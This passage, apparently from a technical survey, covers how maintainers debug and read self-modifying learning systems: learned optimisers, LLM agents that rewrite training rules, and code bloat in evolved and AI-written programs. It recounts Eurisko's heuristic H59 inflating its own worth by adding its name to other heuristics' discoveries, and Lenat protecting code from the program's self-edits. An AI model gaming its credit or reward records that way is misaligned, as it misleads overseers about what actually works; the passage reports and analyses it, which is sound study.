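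Another method is to revert one change at a time from the current version. It needs up to 80 tests, but it shows directly whether the current fault depends on a particular change. It fails if later changes need the reverted one to run, or if two changes each cause the fault, because removing either leaves the other in place. If later changes compensate for a bad one, reverting the bad one can make the system worse. The method suits edits to text and code. A team cannot subtract one weight update from the middle of a training run in the same way, because that update altered the weights that every later update started from.

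The third method swaps one level for an earlier or alternative version and holds the others fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this when they moved the meta agent of a hyperagent without its task agent. The method works best if the levels are in separate places, as in the autoresearch loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine the same code solves tasks and edits the agent, so the maintainer has to run two copies, one for each job. A swap can fail because the parts are incompatible, for example when an old improver cannot read the new log format.

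Even a clean swap can mislead. The table shows the effect of several swaps in the calculation above.

| Starting x | Starting step size | β | x after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | −4.17 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3 | −7.53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.543 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.339 |

Reducing β cures the fault, but starting with a smaller step does not. Changing the starting value of x also makes the symptom disappear without repairing the fault, so a maintainer who tried only that change would blame level 0. The last two rows also show how the bad setting could have entered the system. In a test that started from 0.5, β = 3 would have easily beaten β = 0.1 and passed most acceptance rules.

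When levels interact like this, the maintainer has to test them in combination. Three levels with two versions each give eight combinations. Testing all eight takes moments when each test is a calculation with one number, but if each requires a new training run, a team may be able to test only the few that look most suspicious from its records.

### Eurisko and misplaced credit

Eurisko was an early program that changed its own methods of discovery. Douglas Lenat began work on it in 1976 and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it", and could apply them to problems and to other heuristics. It designed the fleet that won a national space war game tournament in 1981, and won again with a new fleet in 1982.

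Lenat gave every concept and heuristic a record with named slots, including ones for its creator, time of creation and worth. Worth was a number from 0 to 1,000 that rose and fell with the usefulness of the concept or heuristic. When Eurisko made a valuable discovery, the heuristics named as its discoverers shared the credit.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat inspected it and could not see what made it so good. He found out only by watching it run that H59 waited for other heuristics to make promising conjectures and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account based partly on interviews with Lenat, also reports that the heuristic did nothing useful.

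The heuristic H59 corrupted Eurisko's creator slots, which recorded the source of each discovery. Anyone who used those slots to trace the best discoveries would have concluded that H59 was responsible for them. A better test is to remove the heuristic and see whether discoveries become rarer. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat therefore moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

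Accurate records can also lead to the wrong explanation. Ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles because armour thick enough to stop the guns was cheap. Eurisko correctly lowered the worth of energy guns. It also concluded that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one of the game's ranges is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat considered this good advice, but the guns' limited range was not the main reason the ships had lost.

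Eurisko sometimes diagnosed its own mistakes quite well. It once generalised a heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or", but the new version was useless. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, from a narrow one against replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions to a very broad one against changing the main connective anywhere. It tested these rules as competing guesses, giving each only some chance of being followed and recording how well each did. It eventually kept the narrow rule and a variant of another.

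Lenat writes that changes to Eurisko's own control code "always resulted in bugs". According to Johnson, Lenat did much of the repair work himself, letting Eurisko run overnight and weeding out its mistakes in the morning. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko about 40%. Ren and colleagues also note that Eurisko's success relied heavily on a person to judge its results and remove unproductive heuristics.

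### Instability in learned optimisers

Learned optimisers, the networks that compute weight updates for other networks, have a similar credit assignment problem. A level 2 process trains an optimiser by running it on a practice network for a number of steps, measuring the practice network's error and adjusting the optimiser to reduce it. This requires working out how each part of the optimiser contributed to an error that may appear thousands of steps later.

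Metz and colleagues showed that both long and short practice runs cause problems. In a long run, the gradient that level 2 uses to adjust the optimiser can grow exponentially. In the x²/2 calculation, for example, a step size of 2.8 makes x grow by a factor of 1.8 at every step, and the effect on x of a tiny change in the step size grows even faster. Metz and colleagues found similar growth in practice across a variety of settings. They also found that after enough steps, two almost identical optimisers can produce very different results, so level 2 has no smooth slope to follow.

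Splitting the run into short segments avoids the explosion but can give level 2 the wrong direction. In one experiment, Metz and colleagues tuned the learning rate of Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, starting near the best value. With very short segments, the tuning lowered the learning rate and made the results worse. The combined signal from the segments tended to point opposite to the true direction. Each adjustment followed from its own segment, and the harm showed only over the whole run.

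To fix this, they averaged the results over small random variations of the optimiser and combined two estimates of the gradient, giving more weight to the less noisy one. The resulting optimiser trained a small image classifier faster than tuned hand-designed methods, but it was specialised for that type of network.

More recent designs remain stable on much larger tasks. Training VeLO, a learned optimiser from 2022, took the equivalent of 4,000 months on one of Google's AI chips, and it still failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a much simpler optimiser in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor, using only tiny images. It ran stably on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the tasks it was trained on.

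Much of Celo2's improvement over its predecessor, Celo, came from two design changes. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, so the network's raw output cannot produce a huge step, and it leaves the overall step size to the user. Celo also learned a schedule for the step size, and Moudgil and colleagues attribute its failure on large tasks to this. Users of Celo2 have to tune the step size for each task, but they can also correct it directly when training diverges.

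Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, then improved the training of such optimisers. Their method starts many practice runs from a state saved late in an earlier run, where failures are more common. Relying heavily on these late starts alone made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse, so they had the learned optimiser imitate a reliable hand-designed one at first and gradually phased out the imitation. A Celo2 optimiser trained this way beat AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, on every task they tried. It also beat Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, on two small language models, but Muon did better on one with 1.3 billion parameters.

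Huang and colleagues explain that small errors by the optimiser still add up over a run, so later steps are more likely to diverge. When a practice network diverges, it produces a very large gradient at level 2. The algorithm that trains the learned optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and the large one distorts them. Somebody watching only the practice network's error may see a brief spike and then a recovery, while the distorted averages continue to affect later changes to the optimiser. To undo the damage, a maintainer has to restore both the optimiser's weights and the running averages from before the spike.

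## Reading a learning rule that is stored in a neural network

After a damaging spike, a maintainer can restore a learned optimiser's weights from an earlier copy without knowing what those weights compute. But repairing the rule, or predicting how it will behave on a larger model, requires understanding what it does. The rule has no source code in the usual sense. Its file holds between about two hundred and two hundred thousand numbers, and the program that runs it only combines those numbers with the inputs.

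Some researchers treat the rule like a physical system and measure how it responds. Others fit a formula to its behaviour, or avoid having to interpret a network by asking a language model to write the rule as code.

### Measuring the response to a gradient

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied optimisers that treat each weight of the practice network separately. At step k, the optimiser receives the gradient gₖ for a weight xₖ, updates an internal state hₖ and uses the new state to change the weight:

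hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + w · hₖ₊₁

F is a recurrent neural network, which combines its previous state with each new input. The readout w is a fixed list of numbers that turns the state into a change in the weight. Hand-designed optimisers fit the same two equations with a simpler F. Momentum, for example, adds up past gradients and shrinks the older ones at each step. Its state is one number, and F(h, g) = βh + g.

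In the first measurement, an engineer keeps the rule's state fixed, tries a range of gradients and plots the change in the weight that each one causes. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum moves the line up or down, depending on recent gradients. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of the line. RMSProp, which takes smaller steps where gradients have been large, changes the slope. The engineer can look for these shapes in the plot of an unfamiliar rule, however many numbers its state contains.

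An invented optimiser with one state number h receives a gradient g, updates its state to F(h, g) = tanh(0.9h + g), and changes the weight by −0.01 times the new state. Tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. Starting from h = 0, a plot of the weight change against the gradient has a slope of −0.01 in the middle and flattens at both ends, so this rule clips large gradients.

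The second measurement looks for *fixed points*, states that stay where they are while the gradient stays constant. With a gradient of zero, the invented rule has a fixed point at h = 0. Near it, tanh is almost straight, and the rule becomes

hₖ₊₁ ≈ 0.9hₖ + gₖ.

This is momentum with β = 0.9. A gradient's effect on later steps fades as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These weights add up to 10, so the rule's memory is about ten steps long. With β = 0.99, it would be about a hundred.

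If the gradient stays at 1 instead, the state settles at about 0.95. The middle of the plot is then only about half as steep, so a run of large gradients roughly halves the learning rate. A single line of code therefore produces clipping, momentum and an adaptive step size.

When the state has N numbers, the slope of 0.9 becomes a table called the Jacobian, which gives the effect of each state number on each number in the next state. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the state grows or shrinks without mixing with the others, and its eigenvalues βⱼ are the rates. Along each direction,

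vⱼ(k+1) = βⱼvⱼ(k) + αⱼgₖ + constant,

where vⱼ is the position in that direction and αⱼ is a learning rate. Near a fixed point, a learned optimiser is therefore equivalent to N momentum methods running side by side, and the size of each eigenvalue gives the length of that method's memory.

### What the measurements found

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks. One fitted random linear regressions, and another minimised the Rosenbrock function, a two-variable function with a curved valley. The other two trained small networks, one with 8,577 parameters to separate two crescents of points and one with 82,250 to recognise handwritten digits. All four optimisers had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers tried 2,500 settings for each of those methods on each task.

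On the first three tasks, the state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for most of the momentum. The most convincing case was an optimiser for linear regression that performed exactly as well as momentum. Its main eigenvalue and learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, and running only the direction associated with that eigenvalue reproduced the full network's behaviour almost exactly. With more training, this optimiser began to outperform momentum.

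All the optimisers could clip, but how much they did so depended on the task. The Rosenbrock optimiser often received gradients large enough to reach the flat part of its plot, but the regression optimiser rarely did. The regression and digit optimisers also had learning rate schedules. Even with a gradient of zero, their states kept moving for a while in directions that didn't change the readout's output, so the weights stayed still while the learning rate rose and then fell. Large gradients lowered the learning rate by drawing the state towards other fixed points, as in the invented rule. RMSProp has a similar effect but works differently.

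The digit optimiser was harder to explain. It had a line of fixed points, and it spread its momentum over several eigenvalues. Its plot also bent back at the ends, meaning that a very large gradient caused a smaller step than a moderately large one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw this with several random seeds but could not explain it. The optimiser also used lower learning rates for bias terms than for connection weights. Biases tended to have larger gradients, which may be how the network distinguished them from weights, but the researchers stress that they found only a correlation.

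They analysed only the best optimiser for each task, and they say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together. The eigenvalues also describe the rule only near a fixed point, but an investigation often starts with a gradient far outside the normal range. The plot doesn't rely on this approximation, so a maintainer can extend it to gradients a hundred times larger than usual and see what the rule would do.

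### Larger learned optimisers

The plot is easy to read because these optimisers have a single input. OPEN, a learned optimiser for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), also takes inputs such as how long training has lasted and how many neurons have stopped responding. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) examines OPEN's momentum, update sizes and randomness, but concludes that it is difficult to make strong claims about OPEN's behaviour because it has so many components.

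In VeLO, according to *Celo* (2025), a recurrent network generates the weights of a smaller network, which computes the updates. A reader has to understand both networks, because the plot for the smaller one changes whenever the recurrent one generates new weights. The same paper describes an older design, NNAdam, whose network only adjusts Adam's settings. A maintainer can log those settings and knows what each one means, even if the reason for an adjustment remains unclear.

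Celo2 is easier to read than VeLO because people designed its memory. It keeps three running averages of past gradients, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. A reader can find these timescales in the source code without computing eigenvalues. The opaque part is a small network with two layers of eight units. Moudgil and colleagues also tried layers of 4, 16 and 32 units, and all did worse when training a language model with 30 million parameters. Removing an output that scaled the size of each update simplified the network and lowered the loss from 3.900 to 3.812.

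Celo2's learned network may contribute little to its performance. Moudgil and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters using Muon and, separately, a version of Celo2 that differed only in processing the output of its learned network where Muon processes a running average of gradients. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.35588 and 3.35636. A team with that result could use Muon and avoid having to interpret a network.

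Very small networks can also help people study other learning systems. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* fits networks of one to four units to the choices of animals and people in six tasks with rewards. These networks often predicted choices better than classical models and as well as larger networks, and they are small enough for the same kind of dynamical analysis. An engineer could try fitting such a network to the behaviour of a large learned rule, but a copy that matches the rule's ordinary behaviour may still differ from it in rare cases.

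### Translating the network into a formula

In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced a learned optimiser with a formula, a process called *symbolic distillation*. They ran the optimiser on training tasks and recorded its inputs and the updates it produced. A *symbolic regression* program then generated random formulas from operations such as addition, square roots and tanh, altered the ones that best fitted these records, and repeated the process. The program penalised complexity, so the team could choose between a short formula that fitted roughly and a long one that fitted closely.

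One formula came from an optimiser that saw the 20 latest gradients. It can be written as

change in weight = −s(t) · erf(sinh(gₜ) + Σ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)), with s(t) = 0.013 · exp(−0.835 asinh(t)).

The sum is a form of momentum, with a coefficient cᵢ for each past gradient, and s(t) is a step size that shrinks over time. Since erf always lies between −1 and 1, no update can be larger than s(t). Once t is large, s(t) falls to about a seventh of its value whenever t grows tenfold. A maintainer can conclude that the rule will make very small updates late in very long runs, which would be difficult to see in the network's weights.

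The translation can be wrong for large gradients even when it fits well overall. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on rules they already knew. It recovered plain gradient descent exactly and momentum closely. In another test, the true rule contained the term exp(g), but the search returned 1 + g. The two are nearly equal for small gradients, and the formula as a whole explained 98% of the variation. For a gradient of 3, however, exp(g) is about 20 and 1 + g is 4. Someone using that formula to investigate a spike would expect a far smaller response than the rule produces.

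Simpler optimisers kept more of their performance when they were translated into formulas. On a deeper network than the one they had trained on, the simplest of six optimisers had an average loss of 0.08, and its formula had 0.09. Replacing the most complex optimiser with its formula raised the loss from 0.19 to 0.33, although the results varied widely between runs.

A team can avoid the mismatch by discarding the network and running the formula. The formula then doesn't need to match the network, because it is the learning rule in use. Zheng and colleagues did this with a formula that explained 88% of the variation in the network's updates. They tuned its coefficients on an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, which then reached an accuracy of 95.40%, compared with 95.31% for the best of 12 gradient descent settings.

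People can also make the translation by hand if the function is simple enough. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO discourages large changes in behaviour with a penalty. It depends on r, which is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and on A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected:

penalty = max(0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] · A).

The clip function moves r to the nearest value in the allowed range. If ε is 0.2, A is 2 and an action has become 1.5 times as likely, the penalty is (1.5 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.6. If the action is only 1.1 times as likely, there is no penalty.

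Learned Policy Optimisation replaces this formula with a neural network. All seven of its inputs are combinations of r and A, so people can plot its behaviour in full. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network's designers plotted its gradients and then wrote a closed-form version by hand, called Discovered Policy Optimisation. They had also built the network so that the penalty is never negative and is zero when behaviour does not change. A maintainer can rely on these properties without understanding anything else about the network.

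### Readable code and its limits

Goldie and colleagues also compared five ways of producing a rule for reinforcement learning. They trained neural networks, copied these into new networks of the same size or half the width, and fitted formulas to them. They also used OpenAI's language model o3-mini to write rules as code, starting from a standard algorithm and proposing new versions based on the scores of earlier attempts. The table gives the overall rating for each method.

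| Method | Extra trials in the environment | Time to produce | Readability | Ability to handle complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a neural network | Many | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Copy it at the same size | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Copy it at half the width | None | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language model writes code | Few | Fast | Good | Medium |

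The method that handles complex rules best thus produces some of the least readable ones. The researchers rated readability by their own judgement. They rated formulas from symbolic regression as less readable than a language model's code because symbolic regression tends to add unexplained constants, while the language model describes each proposal in words. A maintainer still has to check that the description matches the code.

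For simple rules, a team may be able to get readable code without losing performance. Goldie and colleagues tested an optimiser whose only inputs were each parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. The version written by a language model did best on both familiar and new tasks. When the language model wrote the penalty in PPO, its code did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones, probably because it stayed close to the original PPO formula.

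Both readable methods failed on a version of OPEN without a recurrent memory. Symbolic regression produced formulas that were almost constant. The language model could not make good use of the extra inputs, even when they were explained, and many of its proposals crashed. Goldie and colleagues did not try to fit formulas to recurrent rules. With 19 inputs and a memory of 20 steps, a formula would have 380 variables to choose from, and the search grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

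The opaque version of recurrent OPEN did worse on new tasks than the language model's code, even though that code was almost the same as Adam. The trained network had adapted too closely to its training tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured the language model, because its code used a learning rate tuned for each new task. Goldie and colleagues also trained each rule only once, so chance could have changed some of the rankings.

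They recommend a language model when there are few inputs and a good algorithm to start from, and a neural network when there are many inputs. But o3-mini is an old model, and newer ones can write much more complicated training code, so the failure with OPEN is weak evidence that readable code cannot handle many inputs today.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL is the most prominent recent example of the opaque approach. Its learning rule is a neural network that sets targets for an agent's behaviour and for a set of internal predictions whose meaning people did not specify. Oh reported in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that an earlier rule, Learned Policy Gradient, had developed its own substitute for the value function, the standard estimate of future reward.

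According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the version trained on 57 Atari games scored 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, and beat the hand-designed rules on that benchmark. The rule also worked on games it had never encountered. *AI that develops its own algorithms* (Lehman, 2025) notes that performance improved with the number of different training environments. This gives developers a reason to keep adding environments, even if nobody can read the resulting rule.

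*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) explains part of what its learning rule had learned. Some of the rule's predictions signalled large rewards a moderate time ahead, and others tracked how random the agent's future behaviour would be. A maintainer therefore knows some of the information the rule collects. Finding out how the rule uses that information would take further experiments, such as scrambling one prediction and measuring how the targets change.

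### Rules that rewrite themselves

All these methods rely on the rule staying fixed while people study it, but in a self-referential weight matrix, the rule changes with every input. Irie and colleagues plotted the learning rates of such a matrix and could tell little from the plots about how it worked.

Dynamical analysis could treat the whole matrix as the state, but a 256-by-256 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, so its Jacobian would have about 4.3 billion entries. The matrix may also never settle at a fixed point while its inputs keep changing. An engineer could instead save copies of the matrix at intervals, give each copy the same test inputs and compare the answers, keys and learning rates they produce. This would show when the rule changed but wouldn't explain why it changed.

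Each update adds a single product of two vectors to the matrix, so a log of these vectors and the learning rates accounts for every difference between the starting matrix and the current one. An investigator could use this log to find the inputs that caused the largest changes. As with other weight updates, though, removing one of those changes afterwards would not fully undo its effects.

### A readable rule that changes during training

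A language model can also rewrite a learning rule during training, which keeps each version readable. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, which gives this job to Claude Opus 5.5. The model can edit one program that computes the weight updates and another that measures how training is going. The roughly 100 decisions it made in one image generation run cost $6.42, on top of about $510 for computing.

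The researchers published the edits from four runs and some of the agent's reasons for them. In one run, the agent halved the learning rate of a part of the network because successive gradients there still tended to point in opposite directions. In another, it raised every learning rate after writing, "My explanation from last time was wrong." It also ran experiments, such as switching between two learning rates for several hundred updates at a time and keeping the one that lowered the loss faster. A maintainer can check a reason like the one about gradients against the measurements, which is impossible when the learning rule is stored in a network's weights.

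However, the record has to be read carefully. In the image run, the agent wrote new diagnostics at step 16,000, but its answer arrived too late and they did not run. The same thing happened at step 16,800, and the diagnostics ran only on the third attempt. Anyone reading the agent's code without a record of what ran would be wrong about 1,600 steps of training. In a language run, the agent discovered at update 6,460 that its program for comparing one pass through the data with the next was off by one update. Any earlier decision that relied on this comparison used a faulty measurement, even if the stated reason was sensible.

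Even an accurate reason for an edit does not prove that the edit helped. Bai and colleagues point out that their curves show the results of whole runs, not single edits. They ran most experiments only once and warn that the method may make training harder to reproduce. Each run also produces a new learning rule, so a team that trains ten models has ten rules to read.

A fixed rule is sometimes nearly as good. On a small language model for Amharic, OPAL improved the official recipe's result from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence, where lower is better. The best of several fixed learning rates gave 80.89, and starting OPAL from that rate gave 80.73. Searching over fixed rates takes several complete training runs, but the maintainer then has just one number to understand.

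### Agents that change the network as well

The agent in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reads a network's internal state during training, looks for things the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. It often adds a *code layer*, a small program that becomes part of the network.

In one experiment, a network learned to carry out classical algorithms but failed on problem sizes between those in its training data. Code layers raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the agent was the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working on itself. A code layer that read the model's internal state raised its accuracy on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%.

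A code layer is a partial record of the change because people can read its program. But gradient descent trains the rest of the network, which determines how much each layer affects the network's answers. A layer that looks important in the code may have almost no effect, or the surrounding weights may use its output in a way that isn't visible in its program. A maintainer can test this by switching the layer off and checking which answers change.

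The agent also invents some of its own instruments. One of them, the "phantom gradient", measures what the network needs but lacks, and the agent uses it to decide where the network needs help. If the agent justifies a new layer with this measurement, a reviewer has to understand the instrument before judging the reason. The record should therefore include the new layer, the instrument's exact code, its reading at the time and the alternatives the agent considered.

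A maintainer could not reconstruct what happened during training from the final network alone. doubleAI compared layers added during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing made a difference. To find out what a layer contributed, a maintainer needs a copy of the network from just before the agent added it, with the data and optimiser state from that moment. The maintainer could then resume training from this copy several times with the layer and several times without it, and compare the results.

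## Keeping the accumulated changes small enough to maintain

Some of the changes that a self-improving system accepts do nothing useful, like the penalty in AIDE² that never changed which solution the agent chose. An acceptance rule based only on the score cannot filter them out, because code that does nothing usually does not lower the score.

### Bloat in genetic programming

Researchers met this problem decades ago in genetic programming. The method keeps a population of programs, usually stored as trees of operations, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It makes new programs from high-scoring ones by mutation, which changes part of a program at random, and by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one program with a branch from another. The programs often keep getting longer after their fitness has stopped rising. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*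 (2018) gives a common definition of this *bloat*: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

One explanation is that dead code protects working code. Suppose a program has ten working operations and ten that have no effect. A crossover at a random point hits working code half the time and will probably damage it. With 90 dead operations instead of ten, only one crossover in ten does. The longer program scores no better, but more of its children work, so its descendants spread. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes this theory, in which bigger programs tend to have fitter children.

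Crossover can also add more dead code than it removes. Dead code tends to sit in small branches near the tips of the tree. Crossover can remove such a branch without harm and insert one of any size in its place, so the children that survive are longer on average. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists this as the removal bias theory.

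Programs can grow for reasons unrelated to protection. Very short programs usually cannot do the task, so selection removes them and the average length rises. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews evidence that repeated selection and crossover then cause bloat, and that bloat does not occur when selection ignores the score. There are also more ways to write a long program than a short one. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* points out that every program has a shortest version but can be lengthened indefinitely by adding dead code. A search that wanders among programs with equal scores therefore tends to drift towards longer ones.

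The explanations that depend on crossover apply only loosely to a coding agent, because it does not cut its code at random points. But useless code can still enter along with useful code. If an edit contains one line that raises the score and 30 that do nothing, the acceptance rule keeps all 31.

The standard remedy is a penalty on size, called parsimony pressure. The mildest form keeps the shorter of two programs when their scores are equal. Other systems set a maximum size, or reject any change that leaves the score the same.

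A size penalty can also block progress. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses a simple problem in which the score rises only after a program has gained several copies of the right symbol. No single copy raises the score, so the penalty tends to remove each one before the next is added. A coding agent has the same difficulty if it must write a parser before the tool that uses it. The paper's alternative is a crossover that joins two whole programs, which can supply several copies at once. A coding loop can similarly let a candidate contain several related edits and judge them together.

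Deleting dead code as soon as it appears may not be a good solution either. *Avoiding the Bloat* also cites evidence that pruning it in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse, supposedly because the dead code had been protecting working code.

### Growth in programs written by language models

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems that use language models to evolve programs. Each run lasted 100 rounds. On mathematical problems, the best program at the end typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming contest puzzles, where the starting programs were already long, program length hardly changed.

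The programs grew by a modest third and their scores also rose, so they were not simply bloated. But the later rounds often achieved little that tuning the programs' constants could not. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted only their constants, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. A team could have stopped those runs early, tuned the constants and had fewer changes to maintain.

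The systems also kept restoring code they had removed. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same *lineage*, the chain of parent versions from which a program descends. Lines typically returned five rounds after they were deleted, and the share of returning lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model the parent version's deletion history.

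Code also grew in other experiments. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) evolved programs for estimating causal effects that were longer than the baseline programs on all four benchmarks. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes makes the algorithm perform worse.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an agent that edits itself. It tested 15 coding agents on 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each later stage, the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own earlier program without seeing the tests.

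The study used two measures of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, the researchers gave each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of a program's mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 3, together have a mass of 120. A program made of these 11 functions has an erosion of 200/320, or 62.5%.

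Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one shared function. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for code in 473 open-source projects.

A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid produced cleaner first versions but generally did not slow the decline that followed. With GPT 5.5, it also reduced the share of stages that passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.5 wrote the cleanest code of the models tested, and newer ones may do better.

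Training may encourage models to write long code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points to two possible causes: models that score answers during training tend to favour longer ones, and a common reinforcement learning algorithm lengthens outputs, especially incorrect ones. Researchers have not directly studied how either affects code quality. Models may also delete too little. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) calls this deletion avoidance and tests for it with tasks that require several separate deletions. In a typical task, an eight-word instruction requires removing 34 lines from about 1,550.

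### What complexity costs

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes over time in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and in 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted.

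Much of the rise in complexity came from having more code. After adjusting for project size and development speed, He et al. attributed a 9% increase in complexity to Cursor itself.

In their model, higher complexity was also followed by slower development the next month. But complexity would have to increase by about three times its original level to cancel Cursor's initial boost, so it cannot be the main reason the boost disappeared. He and colleagues think many developers became frustrated and used the tool less. They measured speed partly by lines added, which is a poor guide here because a month spent deleting useless code would look slow.

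Autonomous agents that submit whole changes had similar effects. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that complexity rose by 35% in projects with no sign of earlier AI editors and by 43% in projects that had used one. The first group made 36% more commits (saved sets of changes), but the second gained almost no speed. Some differences in complexity appeared before the projects adopted agents, which makes these estimates less certain.

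Written guidance for agents may limit how much complexity they add to a codebase. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after agents were introduced, complexity rose by 52.7% in the repositories with the least AI configuration and by 26.7% in the rest. Teams that write configuration files may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

These findings apply only partly to systems that modify themselves. In an ordinary project, people can object to a change that works but is badly written. A self-improving loop may accept dozens of changes overnight based on a score, which probably makes the code grow more. An agent that edits itself also has to keep rereading its own code. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2 from the first stage to the last, although harder requirements in later stages may explain part of the increase.

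These measures apply only to learning rules written as code. A rule stored in a fixed-size weight matrix cannot get longer, but training can still make it needlessly complicated, and nobody can remove the excess line by line.

### Whether AI maintainers need simple code

If AI agents will do the maintenance, it may matter less whether people can read the code. He et al. acknowledge that complexity measures were designed for code written by people and may not suit code that machines write and check.

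The best support for this argument comes from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own work. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

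Broken behaviour caused most of this gap. In two thirds of cases, the agent's previous work already failed earlier tests, and agents rarely fixed these failures. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well or better with it than with the developers' code. Their success rate was 2.7 points higher (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1). Neither the size nor the complexity of the earlier change predicted which later tasks would fail.

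People do not always struggle with AI-assisted code either. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, developers extended existing programs without AI help. The trial found no reliable difference in how quickly they extended programs written with an AI assistant and programs written without one.

A team with little time should therefore ensure that accepted changes pass all the old tests before it works on style. But Pan and colleagues' projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and each sequence had only three changes, whereas a self-improving agent may accept 80. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) argues that redundant code burdens AI maintainers too, because it gives them more possible states to reason about.

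People also read code to judge whether it is safe to run. Someone reviewing a new training script must either understand it or rely on an AI system's description of it. If the same model wrote both the script and the description, it may make the same mistake in both.

### Removing changes that make no difference

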